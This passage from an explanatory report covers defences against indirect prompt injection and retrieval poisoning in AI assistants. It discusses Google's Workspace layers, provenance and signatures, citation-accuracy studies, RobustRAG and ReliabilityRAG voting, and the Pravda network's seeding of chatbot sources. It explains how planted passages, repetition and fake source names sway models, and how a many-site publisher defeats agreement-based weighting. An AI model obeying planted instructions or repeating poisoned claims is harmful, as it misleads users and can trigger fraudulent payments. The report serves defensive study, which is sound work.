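Commercial products often combine fixed rules with the filters and training described earlier. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, April 2026) describes how Google protects Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google's fixed rules require confirmation for some actions, sanitize URLs, and restrict which tools the assistant may use in sequence. Such a restriction could, for example, prevent the assistant from sending mail immediately after it reads an outsider's document, though Gavish doesn't list the actual rules.

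A central policy engine holds the settings for these defences. When Google learns of a new attack, its staff can change a setting or block a known text pattern faster than they can retrain a model. Other layers use trained classifiers and language models instructed to resist attacks. Google also trains Gemini to ignore planted instructions.

Google finds new attacks through its own testers, automated attack programs, rewards for outside researchers and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack and record it in a catalogue, and software generates variations for training and testing. To measure a defence's effect, Google simulates attacks on Workspace products with the defence on and off.

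Gavish reports that training has lowered the attack success rate without making Gemini less efficient in normal use, but gives no figures for either. He also doesn't say how often users are asked to confirm an action, or how often they approve a harmful one. So outsiders can't compare Google's protection with CaMeL's or FIDES's, or tell how much of it comes from the fixed rules. He describes indirect prompt injection as a problem that a company has to keep working on and cannot simply solve.

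## Can a system know where a passage came from and how far to trust it?

CaMeL and FIDES depend on labels that sort sources into trusted and untrusted. But "trusted" can mean that a passage comes from its stated author, that it is accurate, or that its author has the right to give the system instructions, and a passage can meet some of these conditions and not others. A finance department can make a mistake in a passage it really did write. A travel agency can give accurate prices and still have no right to tell a company's assistant what to do.

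### Four questions behind one word

| Question | In the travel example |
|---|---|
| Authorship: who wrote the text? | Did the finance department write the passage about repayments? |
| Alteration: has anyone changed it since? | Is the account number the one that the department typed? |
| Reliability: is the writer right about this matter? | Does that account still belong to the company? |
| Authority: may the writer give the assistant instructions? | May the passage make the assistant start a payment? |

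Suppose the company moved its account to another bank in June and nobody updated the handbook. The passage would be genuine and unaltered, but the number would be wrong. Such errors can occur without an attacker. In 2024, Google's AI Overview suggested putting glue on pizza. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to unreliable content on web pages, which may have been exactly as their authors wrote them.

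Reliability also depends on the subject. The travel agency is the best source for its own invoice numbers but a poor one for the company's deadlines. Authority is a separate matter, since under OpenAI's Model Spec even a document by a reliable author has none by default.

A shared folder makes it hard to tell even who wrote a file. Several agencies upload files to the supplier folder, and some files have more than one editor, so the label "supplier folder" identifies a group of possible writers. To be safe, a system has to treat every file as if the least trusted member of that group had written it.

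### Records that travel with a passage

Storage systems usually record which account uploaded a file, when, and who may edit it. The harness can copy these details into each passage's record when it splits the file, although many systems lose them during preparation. The details have to come from the storage system because an outsider can forge a name inside the document. Even a correct record identifies only the account, and someone with a stolen password could have used it.

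A list of write permissions shows who could have changed a text. If only three finance employees can edit the handbook, an outsider has to deceive one of them or take over an account to change it. The list must cover past permissions as well as current ones, because a folder that is now restricted may still contain text added when everyone could edit it.

A digital signature can reveal whether a text has been altered since it was signed. The author's software computes a hash of the text, a short number that changes if even one character changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. If an attacker replaces one digit of an account number in the text, the check fails.

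Signatures are hard to use in retrieval systems because a signature normally covers a whole file, while the model receives a converted piece of it. The harness can check the file before splitting it and store the result with each passage, or the author can sign every passage separately. Neither method shows that a text is current. Last year's signed announcement still passes the check, so the system also needs an expiry date or a list of withdrawn documents.

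Content credentials extend this idea to published media. Under the C2PA standard, software attaches a signed record of a file's origin and editing history, most often to images and video but also to PDFs. The standard also allows software to embed the record in plain text as invisible characters. A sanitiser that deletes invisible characters to stop hidden instructions could also remove this record.

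Few researchers have built provenance records into RAG systems. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes two examples. D-RAG distributes provenance records and access control across several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers ties cryptographic provenance to the path from evidence to answer.

| Tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source details from the storage system | Which account supplied the text | Who was using the account |
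| Write permissions | Who could have changed the text | Who did |
| Signature or content credential | That a key holder signed this exact text | Whether the text is true or current |
| Citation in an answer | Which source the model points to | Whether the source supports the answer |
| Tracing | Which passage produced the answer | Whether its author meant to deceive |

The company still has to decide which sources are reliable and which have authority, because none of these tools can determine that. It might decide, for example, that only the finance department may set account numbers, and then use the records to apply that rule.

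### Citations and how often they are right

A citation lets the reader check an answer against its source. In some systems the model writes the reference, so it can invent one. In others the model chooses from numbered passages and the harness supplies the link. The harness can then ensure that the source exists, but the source may not support the sentence that cites it.

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Finding an article from an excerpt is an unusual request, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary questions.

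The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested more typical use in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published that October. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, in 31% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%.

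In a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*, Wu and colleagues checked, sentence by sentence, whether sources supported models' answers to medical questions. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources didn't support about 30% of its individual statements. All three studies tested products that have since changed. None involved an attacker, so they measure how often answers don't match their sources when no one is trying to mislead the system.

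An accurate citation can also lead to a planted passage. If the assistant cites the supplier's file for the false account number, the citation correctly identifies the source, but the number is still wrong. The citation helps only if the employee notices that a supplier's file is an odd place to find the company's own bank details.

### Tracing a wrong answer back

Once someone notices a false answer, an investigator can look for the passage that caused it by rerunning the question, leaving out a different passage each time. If the false answer disappears when one passage is missing, that passage is responsible. This method fails when two planted passages give the same false answer, because removing either one leaves the other. The investigator can then ask the question with each passage alone.

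Xu and colleagues describe two research systems that automate this work. RAGForensics uses a language model to judge retrieved texts in successive rounds, and *Who Taught the Lie?* scores each text's responsibility using signals from the retrieval and the response. Another survey, *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), treats tracing as a separate stage of defence, after retrieval, reranking and generation.

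Tracing a passage to its source comes too late for the first victim, but it can protect others. If the company has recorded which account uploaded the passage, it can remove the passage and inspect everything else the account supplied. The company also needs a log of what the model received.

### Which signs of reliability models respond to

A harness could put each passage's origin in the context window and let the model weigh it. Whether this works depends on what the model treats as a sign of reliability. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models web pages that disagreed on contested questions. The models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references or a neutral tone.

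Explicit source names have more effect. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements attributed to different sources. The models generally preferred statements from governments and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media. Repeating the statement from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

An attacker can exploit both kinds of cue. Anyone can write a passage that closely fits a question, copy it several times, or put an official name at the top. A harness can prevent fake source names by writing the source line itself and removing imitations, but the model may still give more weight to repetition than to that line. Some researchers therefore use a procedure outside the model to compare the passages.

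### One answer from each passage

RobustRAG, built by Xiang and colleagues, has the model produce a separate answer from each passage or small group of passages, then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but not the others.

The simplest way to combine answers is a vote, which suits multiple-choice questions. Suppose that ten clean passages would give $a$ votes to the leading answer and $b$ to the next. An attacker replaces $m$ of them. At worst, every replaced passage had voted for the leader and every planted one votes for its rival, so the new lead is

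$$(a-m)-(b+m)=(a-b)-2m .$$

The leading answer is sure to win only if the original lead is greater than twice the number of planted passages. With at most two planted, it has to exceed four:

| Clean vote | Lead | Worst case with two planted | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 2 | 6 | 6 to 4 | Yes |
| 7 to 3 | 4 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 6 to 4 | 2 | 4 to 6 | No |

Xiang and colleagues express the same condition differently. They count only the votes of the clean passages that remain after the planted ones have pushed some out, and they require the leading answer to be ahead by more than the number of planted passages. In the 8 to 2 case, the clean vote is at worst 6 to 2, a lead of four, which is more than the two planted passages.

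The guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain, so it covers instructions as well as false claims, and the system doesn't have to recognise either. But it protects the majority's answer, which can be wrong. It also weakens when few passages address the question. Suppose three of the ten clean passages give the right answer and seven give none. If two planted passages replace two of those three, the planted answer wins by two votes to one.

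Free-text answers need another method, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those whose count reaches a threshold. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. With the default settings for short answers and ten usable responses, the threshold is two, so an attacker would need two planted passages to add a keyword that no other answer contains.

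A second version combines the answers while the model is writing. At each step, the model reads each passage alone, and the system adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. No passage can add more than 1 to any word's total. For long answers, if the totals of the two leading words are too close, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any passages.

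In tests with one planted passage among ten, the guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Without an attack, the system answered 53% to 71% of the short-answer questions correctly, which left many correct answers without a guarantee. With five planted passages among ten, the guarantee covered no questions. The main tests used Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, with 100 questions per set. Computing the guarantee requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so the percentages describe the test questions and don't certify an answer to a new one.

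Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. They succeeded 37% to 100% of the time on the undefended systems and at most 15% of the time with RobustRAG, which took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a weaker result for its own version of the defense, a vote over separate answers. Voting reduced its attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. Adding keyword search and a reranker lowered the rate to 21.3%, but the system then took 11 times as long.

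### Giving some passages more weight

RobustRAG gives an official manual and an anonymous forum one vote each. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the search ranking as evidence of reliability. Like RobustRAG, it gets a separate answer from each document. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents. For example, if the largest consistent sets are documents 1, 2 and 3 and documents 1, 2 and 5, it keeps 1, 2 and 3. The language model then reads the chosen documents together, which preserves more detail than a list of keywords.

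The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contains a planted instruction. The question columns give the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct, and the biography columns give the quality score it assigned, out of 100.

| System | Questions, no attack | Planted first | Planted last | Biographies, no attack | Planted first | Planted last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
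| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG also proves that if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and the contradiction test is accurate enough, the chance of keeping a planted document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. The accuracy requirement is strict. With eight clean documents, the test must find false contradictions in fewer than 6.25% of clean pairs.

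For larger collections, the system draws small random samples in which higher-ranked documents appear more often. With 50 documents and the weights that Shen and colleagues chose, a sample of two includes the top document about 19% of the time and the last one about 0.1% of the time. A planted document ranked 50th is therefore almost never sampled, but one ranked first appears in about four of the 20 samples. On one set of news questions, Mistral 7B's accuracy stayed at 72% when the planted document was last and fell to 54% when it was first.

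The two teams disagree about whether to give rank this much weight. Shen and colleagues argue that developers have worked for more than two decades to make web search engines resist manipulation. Xiang and colleagues exclude rank and dates from their evidence because attackers can manipulate both. The better assumption depends on the search system. An established web search engine ranks pages partly by the site's reputation, whereas a company's embedding search ranks passages only by their similarity to the query.

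Reliability can also come from a source's record. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, obtain one answer $\hat y_i$ from each source $i$ and choose

$$\hat y=\arg\max_u\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\mathbb 1(\hat y_i=u),$$

the answer whose supporters have the greatest total weight. To set the weights, the system asks the $N$ sources a series of test questions. It begins with equal weights, finds the winning answers, and computes the share $w_i$ of each source's answers that agree with them. The new weight is $v_i=Nw_i-1$, and the process repeats until the weights settle. Suppose that two of five sources agree with the winners 90% of the time and three do so 30% of the time. The weights are then 3.5 and 0.5, so the two good sources outvote the other three by 7 to 1.5.

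Weighting sources by how much they agree with each other needs no human fact-checkers, but it treats agreement as truth. A source can also earn a high weight on the test questions and later give false information about one topic.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small combinations of passages instead of single ones. It looks for a region of the embedding space that holds more than half of the combinations, and uses the combination at its centre. The method needs most combinations to be free of planted text. With ten passages, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean if two passages are planted, but only 21 are clean if three are. Larger combinations tolerate fewer planted passages, since two are enough to leave only 56 of the 120 triples clean.

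Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate on MS MARCO with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned. Their guarantee limits how far an attacker can shift the combined embedding, but it does not guarantee the answer, because two announcements that differ only in an account number may have very similar embeddings. Their argument that the centre stays among clean combinations also relies on planted and clean texts being separable in the embedding space, although they claim elsewhere in the paper not to need strict separation.

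### Questions that no single passage answers

Judging passages separately works badly when the answer is spread across several. Suppose one company passage puts agency bookings in category B, and another sets a 14-day deadline for category B claims. An employee who asks about the deadline for an agency booking needs both, and a model that reads only one should reply that it doesn't know.

Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured a related problem in systems that check whether each passage by itself supports an answer to the question and discard those that fail. Kumar reports the AUC, the probability that a useful passage scores higher on this check than a useless one; 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.927 for questions that one passage could answer, but 0.523 to 0.643 on three sets of questions that needed several.

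One of the questions is what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The passage about the film names Shirley Temple, and the passage about Temple names the position. The question never mentions Temple, so the passage with the answer looks irrelevant. Discarding passages that looked irrelevant gave worse answers than using no filter in every combination of question set, model size and prompt that Kumar tried.

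The RobustRAG paper tests only questions that one passage can answer, and suggests splitting harder ones into steps. Kumar's results support splitting for filtering. When the check used the right intermediate question, the AUC for later steps rose from 0.546 to 0.840. It reached only 0.637 when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the intermediate questions after reading the top passage. Kumar's preprint has a single author and tests neither voting nor attacks. Splitting a question would also add a risk, because an attacker who planted a false answer to the first step could make the system search for the wrong thing in the second.

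Using larger groups of passages is another compromise. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in ordinary accuracy but weakened the guarantee because fewer groups could vote.

### The Pravda network

All these methods assume that planted passages are few, and voting also assumes that agreement between sources is evidence. Both assumptions fail if one publisher runs many sites. The Pravda network, which the French government agency Viginum exposed in 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin accounts on many sites in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites have few human readers, the group suspected that they are really meant for software that collects text for language models.

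NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in an audit published in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked about each in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 33% of the 450 answers. In 56 answers, or 12%, they linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network had infected Western AI tools with Russian propaganda.

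Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed that reading in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, August 2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly while debunking a claim. The references appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. The researchers therefore attributed them to data voids, or gaps in the available information, and found little evidence of successful manipulation.

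The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard started from claims the network was known to promote, and two of its three wordings favoured the falsehood. Its figure is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users see, but a reasonable measure of what happens when someone asks about the network's chosen subjects. NewsGuard also sells site ratings to AI companies, so it has an interest in the problem. The two studies' figures for links are closer, at 12% and 8%, and links are more direct evidence that a system retrieved the network's pages.

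Later tests also found that the wording of a question matters. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported asking four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources that the institute attributed to the Russian state, a broader category than the Pravda sites. The share was roughly a tenth for neutral questions and a quarter for those that asked for support for a false claim. NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which covered false claims from many sources, found that chatbots repeated them 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as more chatbots searched the web.

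Voting is also least useful in a data void, because if the network's pages are the only ones on a subject, every vote comes from them. In Zscaler's test of a fake site, the result also depended on what else the model could read.

Estimating reliability from agreement could make matters worse. Suppose that six of ten sources belong to one publisher and give the same false answers, while the other four give the true ones. If all ten start with equal weights, the false answers win the vote. The formula of Hwang and colleagues then gives each of the six a reliability of 1 and a weight of 9, and each of the other four a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Further rounds of estimation would produce the same result.

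A system can reduce this risk by putting all passages from one publisher in the same group, so that the publisher has one vote however many sites it owns. This requires knowing who owns each site, and the Pravda sites don't advertise their connection. Even with correct ownership records, the system would miss copying by other publishers. In 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found almost 2,000 links to the network in Wikipedia articles. If a Wikipedia article repeats a claim from one of the linked pages, the claim gets a second vote because Wikipedia is independent of the network.
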